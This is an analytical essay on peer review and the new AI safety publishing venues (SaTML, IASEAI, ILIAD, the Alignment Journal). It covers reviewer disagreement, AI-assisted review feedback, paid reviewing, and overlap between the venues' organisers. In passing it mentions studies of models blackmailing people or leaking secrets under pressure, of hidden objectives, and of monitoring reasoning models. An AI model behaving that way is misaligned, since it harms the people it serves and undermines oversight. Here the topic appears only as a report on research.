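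The 2021 committees agreed least about the best work. One recommended 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The Alignment Journal's editors have to make a similar judgement, because a paper must be as valuable to some researchers as anything else they could read. The editors might disagree about that even if they all knew the literature equally well.

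To explain the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = f + b + e.

A review score can be modelled as the sum of a part that all reviewers of the paper share, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After the chairs corrected for generosity, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal opinion had a variance of 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores was personal opinion.

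Cortes and Lawrence call f the paper's objective quality, but the calculation can't separate quality from a prejudice that all the reviewers share. At a specialist venue, reviewers who had read the same papers and worked with the same people would probably agree more, and the model would count their shared blind spots as part of f. A safety venue could therefore repeat the NeurIPS experiment, find more agreement than NeurIPS did, and still not know whether its reviewers were better judges.

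The 2021 experiment also gives some evidence about errors. The chairs asked senior committee members about the 203 papers on which the committees had split, and received answers about 99. In 48% of the answers, the respondent described the paper as borderline and saw no real disagreement. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The chairs rejected four papers, each accepted by one committee, because the other had found a fatal flaw.

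Specialists should be good at catching these flaws, especially overlooked earlier work. But Beygelzimer and colleagues do not report whether the reviewers who found the flaws knew the subject better or just read more carefully, so their experiment doesn't show that specialists were better at finding them.

Cortes and Lawrence measured papers' later value by counting their citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was weak but significant (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

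The result for accepted papers is weaker evidence against reviewers than it appears, because the committee had already rejected most low-scoring papers and a correlation is hard to detect in a narrow range of scores. Citations would be an even worse measure for alignment theory. A theorem that changed how thirty people work might get only thirty citations, many of them from the authors' friends because the field is small.

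### Overworked reviewers and automated feedback

One argument against general conferences is that their reviewers have too much work. In 2014, NeurIPS gave most reviewers four papers and nobody more than five. ICLR received 11,603 submissions for 2025, 61% more than the year before, and its reviewers wrote 44,831 reviews (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). ICLR also received 151 proposals for its 2026 workshops, up from 122 the year before, and 74 people wrote 417 reviews of them, an average of 5.6 each.

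However, conferences have also recruited more reviewers. AAAI's programme committee almost tripled for 2026, growing faster than the number of papers, so the average member may have had fewer papers to review. Inexperience may be a larger problem than workload, since nearly two-thirds of the committee can't have served the year before. NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, with no clear change in how often two committees disagreed about the same paper. Submissions have more than doubled again since then, and nobody has repeated the test.

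A safety venue with a few dozen submissions can choose its reviewers more carefully than NeurIPS or ICLR can. But many of its reviewers probably review for those conferences too, so they may be just as tired.

Thakkar and colleagues tested whether software could help busy reviewers write better reviews. At ICLR 2025 they randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of a paper's reviews would receive feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review selected for feedback, a system built on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and rude remarks. The system then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review.

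Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though these cases came from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions.

Some of the revisions took little thought. One reviewer had complained that a paper covered only one kind of visual task. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both into the review verbatim. This made the comment more useful to the authors, but it did not necessarily mean that the reviewer understood the paper better.

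Feedback made no significant difference to decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of the others. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because the team told it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the paper. A small venue could easily afford this feedback, and its authors would get clearer reviews. The feedback would help less when a reviewer may have misread a step in a forty-page proof. SaTML's two-week discussion between authors and reviewers is better suited to catching such misreadings.

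### Does paying reviewers help?

Experiments in other sciences show that payment makes reviewing somewhat faster and more reliable. None of them shows that it improves the reviews.

Cotton, Alam and colleagues ran a trial at the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* from September 2023 to March 2024, reported in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*. The journal alternated every two weeks between offering reviewers $250 and offering them nothing. Of the 414 invitations that offered money, 49.8% led to a completed review, compared with 42.2% of the 301 that didn't. Paid reviewers took 11 days and unpaid reviewers took 12. Editors rated about three-fifths of the reports and gave both groups a median of 75 out of 100. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, the same team estimated that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly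 $150,000 a year. They also cite an earlier experiment at an economics journal, where a $100 gift card shortened the median review time by eight days.

Another study, described in *Duration and quality of the peer review process*, found that payment reduced the median wait for a first response from 90 days to 70. The share of responses that took over six months fell from 16% to 1%. The researchers could not compare the quality of the reports.

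*Biology Open* signs up reviewers in advance and pays them £220 a manuscript, but only if the review is punctual and good enough. *Fast & Fair peer review* describes a pilot in late 2024 in which every manuscript got a decision within seven working days. The journal then extended the scheme, and Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports an average decision time of just over five working days, down from more than seven weeks. The pilot was not randomised and covered the papers of only two of the journal's ten editors, and the advance contracts may have mattered more than the money. Journal Metrics (2026) reports that acceptance rates were broadly similar with and without payment.

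The Alignment Journal can expect some gain in speed, based on these results. They are little help in predicting whether its reviews will be more careful, since it plans to pay more than any of these journals did, and more again for excellent work. A larger reward for quality might work where a flat $250 didn't, but this is untested. The biologists also lacked reviewers for some topics, a problem that money doesn't solve. Gorelick (2026), the journal's editor-in-chief, writes in *Biology Open 2025* that a few manuscripts had to go through ordinary review because none of the contracted reviewers had the right expertise. Biology is a huge field, and an alignment journal would probably have this problem much more often.

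### Choosing from a hundred people

Suppose 100 people are qualified to review research in some part of alignment theory, and three of them write a paper together. A strict editor would exclude anyone with an obvious reason to favour the authors. The numbers in the following table are invented, except in the last step, which uses the completion rate for unpaid reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine*.

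| Step | People left |
|---|---|
| Qualified reviewers | 100 |
| Exclude the 3 authors | 97 |
| Exclude 12 recent co-authors | 85 |
| Exclude 5 other colleagues at the authors' institutions | 80 |
| Exclude the half who share a main funder with the authors | 40 |
| Keep the one in four who can check this particular argument | 10 |
| Expect 42% of them to complete a review | About 4 |

The editor could expect four reviews after inviting all 10 suitable people in the world. If each person decides independently, the chance of getting fewer than three reviews is about 14%. Paying reviewers would reduce that to about 6% if it had the same effect as at *Critical Care Medicine*. Dropping the rule on shared funders would double the pool to 20 people and reduce the chance to about 0.2%, even without payment. An editor in a small field therefore has a strong incentive to ignore funding, although a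 common funder may be one reason reviewers share the authors' assumptions.

The situation could be worse than the table suggests. The people best able to check an argument have often worked with its authors, so the exclusions would remove a disproportionate share of the experts. The field has enough reviewers overall, but finding three suitable ones for each paper is difficult. Fifty papers a year with three reviews each would need 150 reviews, or one and a half per person.

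The step about funders is plausible because funding in this field is concentrated. Open Philanthropy (2017), now Coefficient Giving, aimed to provide about half the yearly budget of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. A rule against shared funders would exclude many people from reviewing MIRI's papers, including staff of other organisations Coefficient Giving supports.

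Editors can find more reviewers by looking outside the field. A logician with no interest in AI safety could check a proof and would have few conflicts of interest. But someone else would have to judge whether the theorem matters, and the editor would have to choose that person from the same 40 people, or 80 if shared funding is allowed.

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

In 2016, before deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy had two groups assess some of MIRI's recent work. One group was four technical advisers interested in AI safety: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The other was eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors. Two advisers reviewed each of four papers. Three of the papers also had two outside reviewers, but the fourth had only one because people with the right background were so hard to find. Open Philanthropy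 chose recent papers partly because Christiano might have worked on older ones, which is a small example of the problem in the table.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) is a response by MIRI's director at the time to extracts from the reviews. It quotes both groups on a paper about programs that reason about their own reasoning. The outside reviewer noticed that the authors seemed not to have built a component their proposed applications would need, and warned that non-experts could easily miss this. The advisers mostly doubted that the problem would arise in real AI systems, which they did not expect to work by proving theorems.

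The reviews of a second paper, on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, were similar. An outside reviewer asked for natural examples and objected that the algorithm would be far too slow. An adviser questioned the link to safety, arguing that a system could miss a pattern and still be safe if it was suitably uncertain.

In these extracts, the safety-minded reviewers questioned the assumptions most directly, though critics of specialist review would predict the opposite. But the advisers did not belong to MIRI's school of thought. Soares believed that they disagreed with MIRI about how hard it would be to align an advanced system without understanding the principles of its reasoning. Christiano, the adviser who had thought longest about such questions, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood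 the problem more deeply. A critic could say instead that he had come to share more of MIRI's assumptions, and the reviews can't show which explanation is right.

Both groups found most of the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 instead of the $3 million over two years it had considered. MIRI (2016) replied that two of the papers had led directly to a more important result, "logical induction", and that their value might have been hard to see from the papers alone. The following year, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety reviewed that result very positively. The review was one of the main reasons Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million over three years, although most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. If logical induction is as valuable as that reviewer thought, both groups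 had underrated the two papers that led to it.

This was not a fair test of the two kinds of reviewer. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers about both the relevance of the research and the progress MIRI had made, but used the academics only to help judge progress. The review covered very few papers, which MIRI had nominated, and nobody had to decide whether to publish them.

No one appears to have published a comparison in which a specialist committee and a general one independently review the same safety papers. AAAI is well placed to run one because it already has separate committees for its alignment track and its main track. It could send a sample of alignment submissions to both, as NeurIPS did with its duplicates, and ask both to apply the same criteria. With the authors' permission, it could also insert known mistakes into some papers and count how many each committee found. The experiment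 would need a large sample, because even with 166 papers in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence could say only that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the first one's choices. Finding out which committee had chosen the more valuable papers would take years longer.

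## Are these venues a separate system?

Researchers whose papers NeurIPS rejects can now try SaTML or IASEAI, and before long the Alignment Journal. If enough of them did so, or stopped submitting to NeurIPS in the first place, AI safety would have a publishing system of its own. But "separate system" could describe almost any handful of conferences, so the claim needs conditions that the new venues could fail. Five seem reasonable for each venue:

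1. It has met at least three times, or published for at least three years.
2. It has its own reviewers, who judge full papers.
3. It publishes a permanent record that other researchers can cite.
4. Hiring committees and funders outside the safety community give credit for a paper there.
5. Authors send it their best work first, and not only after a rejection elsewhere.

Three meetings is an arbitrary threshold, but an energetic founder with one good grant can run almost any event twice. Safety research would have a separate system if at least two venues passed all five tests and shared some authors and reviewers. A single successful conference would only be one of computer science's hundreds of specialist outlets.

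### How the venues score

The table leaves out the International Dialogues, the Singapore meetings and The Curve, because people don't go to them to publish research. It includes ACM TRUST, a new conference that will meet in March 2027.

| Venue | Three editions | Own reviewers | Citable record | Outside credit | Authors' first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML | Yes (four) | Yes | Yes | Some | Unknown |
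| Alignment Workshops | Yes (eight) | No | No, only recordings | None for papers | Does not apply |
| ILIAD | No (two) | Yes | Partly, since its proceedings are non-archival | No evidence | Unknown |
| IASEAI | No (two) | Yes, but unnamed | Yes, since 2026 | No evidence | Unknown |
| Alignment Journal | Not yet | Recruiting | Not yet | Too early | Too early |
| ACM TRUST | Not yet | Yes | Planned | Too early | Too early |

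No venue passes all five tests, so the claim fails for now. Many of the failures occur only because the venues are new. IASEAI will probably hold its third meeting in 2027, and the Alignment Journal could have a citable record within months. But FAR.AI's workshops could still fail as they get older, because they can continue without publishing papers.

SaTML comes closest to being a separate system. Its organisers require authors to attach the old reviews to any previously rejected paper. They could therefore check whether authors choose SaTML first by counting how many submissions arrive with reviews and how many of those they accept. If nine in ten papers came without reviews, SaTML would look like a first choice, provided authors follow the rule. The organisers have not published these counts, and no other safety venue seems to collect the information.

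### Where ten prominent papers went

If the new venues were becoming the main outlets for alignment research, some of the field's best-known papers should have appeared at them. The next table follows ten alignment papers from 2025. The selection is a judgement about which papers other researchers discuss and cite most, not a citation ranking. It leaves out papers from 2026 because they have had too little time to collect citations.

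| Paper | First public version | Peer-reviewed version |
|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) | Preprint, January | ICML 2025, as a position paper |
| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues) | Preprint, January | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* |
| *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues) | Preprint, February | NeurIPS 2025 |
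| *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues) | Preprint, February | ICML 2025, then *Nature* |
| *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues) | Anthropic, March | None known |
| *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues) | OpenAI, March | None known |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues) | Google DeepMind, April | None known |
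| *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues) | Anthropic, April | None known |
| *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues) | Anthropic, June | None known |
| *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues) | Preprint, July | None known |

All ten papers appeared online before any peer review. At least four later passed review at a machine learning conference or journal, and the other six may also have passed review somewhere since. None of the ten has a known version at SaTML, IASEAI or ILIAD.

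*Emergent Misalignment* is the clearest example of alignment research appearing in mainstream venues. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They presented the work at ICML and then published a version in *Nature*, a journal known across the sciences.

Five of the six papers without a known review came from AI companies. These companies don't need a journal to attract readers, and their researchers already have jobs. For this kind of work, the new venues may compete mainly with company websites rather than with NeurIPS.

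The sample is somewhat unfair to the new venues, which had little to offer these authors in early 2025. IASEAI did not yet publish full papers, the Alignment Journal was not accepting submissions, and SaTML's next deadline was in September. The Alignment Journal would also have rejected some of the ten papers. *Agentic Misalignment*, for example, tests whether existing models will blackmail people or leak secrets under pressure. The journal especially welcomes rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced systems, but it would still want such a paper to make a theoretical or conceptual advance.

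Well-known researchers have also sent papers to the new venues. Phuong and Krakovna published their tests of stealth and situational awareness with IASEAI, and Aaronson's paper on random neural networks went to ODYSSEY. But FAR.AI staff still send their own papers to the main conferences, including the *Obfuscation Atlas*.

### People who help to run more than one venue

In a separate system, many of the same people would review and organise for several venues. One way to check is to compare these lists of names:

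- SaTML's chairs, steering committee and roughly 125 programme committee members for 2026;
- the 17 people who have served on FAR.AI's named programme committees;
- the six chairs of AAAI's alignment track since 2025;
- the editors and advisers whom the Alignment Journal has named;
- IASEAI's officers and the Council members whose names are public;
- the organisers and reviewers of ACM TRUST.

Only two of the more than 300 people listed appear on more than one list, and both work on alignment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell has chaired AAAI's track, served on a FAR.AI committee and become a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. Victoria Krakovna has served on a FAR.AI committee and advised the journal. The overlap could be larger, because IASEAI has not named its reviewers and the Alignment Journal is still recruiting.

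The number rises if we include bodies that don't select papers. Yoshua Bengio has chaired AAAI's track, co-founded the International Dialogues and served on the Singapore Consensus committee. Stuart Russell is president of IASEAI and also belongs to the Dialogues and the Singapore committee. Bengio and Russell connect the policy meetings to each other more than they connect the research venues.

The only link between SaTML's leadership and the alignment groups is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, as well as computing power. Its advisory board includes Bengio and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who sits on SaTML's steering committee, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025).

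SaTML has closer ties to the older security conferences. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Organizing Committee* page lists Nicolas Papernot, SaTML's co-founder, as a programme chair of the 2026 symposium and Alina Oprea, who reviews for SaTML, as its general chair. Somesh Jha, another member of SaTML's steering committee, co-chaired a 2026 workshop that used the IEEE security community's submission site. SaTML therefore shares more leaders with this community than with all the other safety venues combined.

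SaTML's steering committee also includes Been Kim, who works on interpretability, and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry from the field of AI ethics. Neither is among the publicly named officers and Council members of IASEAI. SaTML seems to have brought in ethics researchers without creating a formal link to IASEAI, the association that represents them.

SaTML's reviewers overlap with its authors, which is a sign of a real community. Sahar Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the paper on time bombs, was on the programme committee that year. The committee also appears to have included co-authors from the DataFilter paper and from the position paper on federated learning. Committee members who also submit papers know the literature and have a stake in the conference's reputation, although the chairs have to keep them away from their own submissions.

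### ACM TRUST, a newcomer with different people

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional society for computer scientists, will hold its TRUST conference in Washington and online on 7–9 March 2027, according to ACM TRUST's *ACM Conference on Trustworthy and Responsible AI and Computing Systems*. The organisers plan six symposia and thirty further tracks on fast-moving subjects, and want to bring together people from machine learning, cybersecurity, policy, education, healthcare and infrastructure.

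ACM TRUST's *Call for Research Papers* lists poisoned training data, backdoors, privacy, fairness and formal verification, all of which would suit SaTML too. It also lists smart electricity grids, financial risk and medical AI, but not alignment.

Yet ACM TRUST and SaTML do not seem to share any reviewers or organisers. ACM TRUST's *Technical Program Committee* lists 94 reviewers across the six symposia. One name, Yang Zhang, also appears on SaTML's committee, but SaTML's Yang Zhang works at the CISPA research centre in Germany and ACM TRUST's at the University of North Texas. None of the chairs in ACM TRUST's *Organizing Committee* appear on the other lists.

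Of the ten people on ACM TRUST's *Steering Committee*, three work for the US Air Force's basic research office and one for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. None of the alignment meetings has an equivalent group. Officials like these could help researchers find government money and military users, whereas FAR.AI's committees mostly connect them with AI companies and philanthropic funders.

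For authors, ACM TRUST looks like an ordinary computer science conference. Reviewing is double-blind. Papers are limited to nine pages, including any appendix, so the forty-page proof about obedience under observation would have to be cut by more than three-quarters.

ACM TRUST is weak evidence that AI safety is becoming a separate system. It is another venue with "trustworthy AI" in its name, but an alignment researcher would probably meet nobody there from ILIAD, IASEAI or an Alignment Workshop.

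### Indexes, rankings and careers

Universities often judge publications using databases such as Scopus, which index papers and the citations between them. Some universities count only indexed publications when they assess staff. To be indexed, a new venue has to show that it reviews papers properly and will last.

ACM TRUST's organisers are relying on ACM's reputation. Before the conference had accepted any papers, one group of track chairs predicted in *EA Track on Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Digital Health* that the indexes Scopus and EI Compendex would cover the accepted papers. Authors may believe this prediction because ACM has published computing research for decades.

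SaTML benefits from IEEE's reputation in the same way, and the bibliography dblp lists its proceedings. IASEAI gets some of this benefit through its publisher, AAAI Press, which checks each paper's format, supplies detailed metadata and registers a DOI. But a DOI does not mean that Scopus has accepted the proceedings or that a hiring committee has heard of them.

The Alignment Journal has no society behind it. In *An Alignment Journal*, the planners promised "stable indexing" along with citations and archival records. But they have no published articles to support an application for indexing, so an author who needs an indexed publication this year would be taking a risk.

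Rankings are harder for the new safety venues to enter. CSRankings, a popular website, ranks computer science departments by their staff's papers at a short list of leading conferences. In 2025 the list included NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, but none of the new safety venues. A paper could therefore improve a department's ranking if it appeared at the IEEE symposium, but not if it appeared at SaTML. Another well-known ranking, from the Australasian association CORE, grades conferences partly on their submission and acceptance figures, and neither SaTML nor IASEAI has published complete figures.

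Universities celebrate some work in this area. Imperial College London publicised SaTML's best paper award, and Boston University announced Andrea Lincoln's appointment to the Alignment Project's board. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reported that its member Nathan Walker had presented an index of AI and human rights at IASEAI's 2026 conference, though its headline, *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, named the venue and not IASEAI.

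Announcements like these show that a university thinks the news is good for its image, but not that a hiring committee would choose a candidate with two SaTML papers over one with a single NeurIPS paper. Researchers could test how committees weigh the venues by asking them to compare invented CVs that differ only in where the papers appeared.

### Donors and professional societies

Philanthropists pay for most of the meetings and publications that alignment researchers run. FAR.AI's largest known events funder is Coefficient Giving, IASEAI's is the Future of Life Institute, and the Alignment Journal has a year of funding from a pooled fund. SaTML and ACM TRUST belong to professional societies, which publish the conferences' papers under established rules.

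Donors allow a new venue to start quickly and pay for things that an academic society normally would not. If the Alignment Journal paid reviewers the planned average of $3,000 a paper, a hundred papers would cost its donors $300,000, and authors would pay nothing.

ACM collects money from authors and their universities instead. About 3,000 institutions have agreements that cover some 76% of its conference papers. ACM TRUST will charge other authors $500 if they belong to ACM or one of its special interest groups and $750 otherwise, unless they qualify for a waiver. If 24 of every 100 papers came from authors who paid the full $750, their fees would total $18,000. Universities would provide additional money through their agreements, and the charge covers publication, not reviewing, so the money in the two models pays for different things. But the figures show how much more the journal would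 need from its donors.

The society model is awkward for independent researchers, who are common in AI safety. A professor whose university has an agreement pays nothing personally, but a researcher living on a small grant may have to pay $750. The price may rise after 2027, the last year of ACM's subsidised rates.

The Alignment Journal also relies on donors, and its planners acknowledged in their first announcement that funders "will naturally influence how the journal develops". They said they wanted to build a self-sustaining institution that belonged to the field, but did not explain what would replace donor money. Charging authors would remove one of the journal's advantages, and few libraries would subscribe to something that anyone can read for free.

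A society can also influence a conference, through its publication policies and its choice of events to sponsor. But societies don't usually have a view about how dangerous advanced AI is, while Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute have strong ones. A theorist whose work suggested that the danger was small might worry more about a venue that depends on such donors, even if its editors were fair.

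How a venue is funded also affects what its survival proves. Donors can keep a meeting going because they think the field needs it, whether or not many researchers would pay to attend. A conference funded by fees needs authors who want to publish there. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy held its 47th edition in 2026, which is good evidence that security researchers value it. Eight Alignment Workshops in just over three years show that FAR.AI's donors value them, and the attendance shows that researchers like to come when invited. Backing from a professional society doesn't guarantee survival, and SaTML had no visible call for 2027 by early October.

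### A supplement, a new field or several communities?

One view is that the new venues supplement the machine learning conferences. FAR.AI's workshops are the clearest example. The organisers scheduled five of the eight for dates next to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and their *Events* page advertised the San Diego meeting as "held just before NeurIPS". Attendees could also present a paper at NeurIPS the same week.

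The Alignment Journal's planners also describe their project as filling a gap. They accept that journals and machine learning conferences already serve parts of alignment research. They give priority to papers that deserve more rigorous review than a blog post gets but don't suit a conference, which suggests they aren't trying to replace NeurIPS. They also warn that poor coordination with other initiatives could harm the field.

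The other view is that these venues are the start of an independent field. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel pointed to game theory and cybernetics as examples of this kind of growth, where a conference came first and a journal followed. In SaTML's first call, Papernot also described a community that would aim to build trustworthy systems. By 2026 the stated aim on the IEEE SaTML website was to establish "trustworthy machine learning", which sounds more like the name of a field, though the organisers may not have considered the change important.

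Archival rules give some support to the view that these venues are a separate system. Authors who publish a paper at SaTML or IASEAI, or in the Alignment Journal, cannot also publish it at NeurIPS, so they have to choose. IASEAI has also begun to attract smaller meetings. The organisers of AIMII held their first workshop on the last day of the 2026 conference, much as safety researchers once attached workshops to NeurIPS.

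The evidence fits several small communities better than the single group that both views assume. Security researchers gather at SaTML and the older security conferences. Ethics and policy researchers have IASEAI, and five years before SaTML first met, they already had a yearly conference on AI, ethics and society that AAAI and ACM run together. Alignment theorists have ILIAD and the Alignment Journal. All of these communities use the word "safe", but it can mean safe from hackers, safe for patients and minorities, or safe from a machine with its own goals.

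The venues' programmes cover different subjects. Walker shared his IASEAI panel with the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the editor of its index of AI and democratic values, and a representative of the human rights group WITNESS. None of their subjects would fit the Alignment Journal's present scope. SaTML's 2026 keynote speakers included Monika Henzinger on differential privacy for changing datasets, which few people at ILIAD study.

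Alignment venues differ in location and subject. Besides its main workshops, FAR.AI runs weekly seminars in Berkeley and specialised events such as ControlConf, which took place in London in March 2025 and dealt only with AI control. A researcher in that area could therefore attend safety meetings for a year and meet few theorists.

There are some signs of common ground. In their first announcement, the Alignment Journal's planners recommended a book on machine learning benchmarks by Moritz Hardt, who gave another of SaTML's 2026 keynotes. Theorists and security researchers both distrust average scores, and a proof that a defence works against every attacker could interest both groups. Hadfield-Menell's several roles also connect the theorists and FAR.AI to AAAI, though not to SaTML.

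Committee lists can miss the influence of one venue on another, because people read papers from conferences they never attend. Citations would be a better measure. There are already enough papers from SaTML 2026, IASEAI 2026 and the ODYSSEY proceedings to count how often each group cites the other two and NeurIPS.
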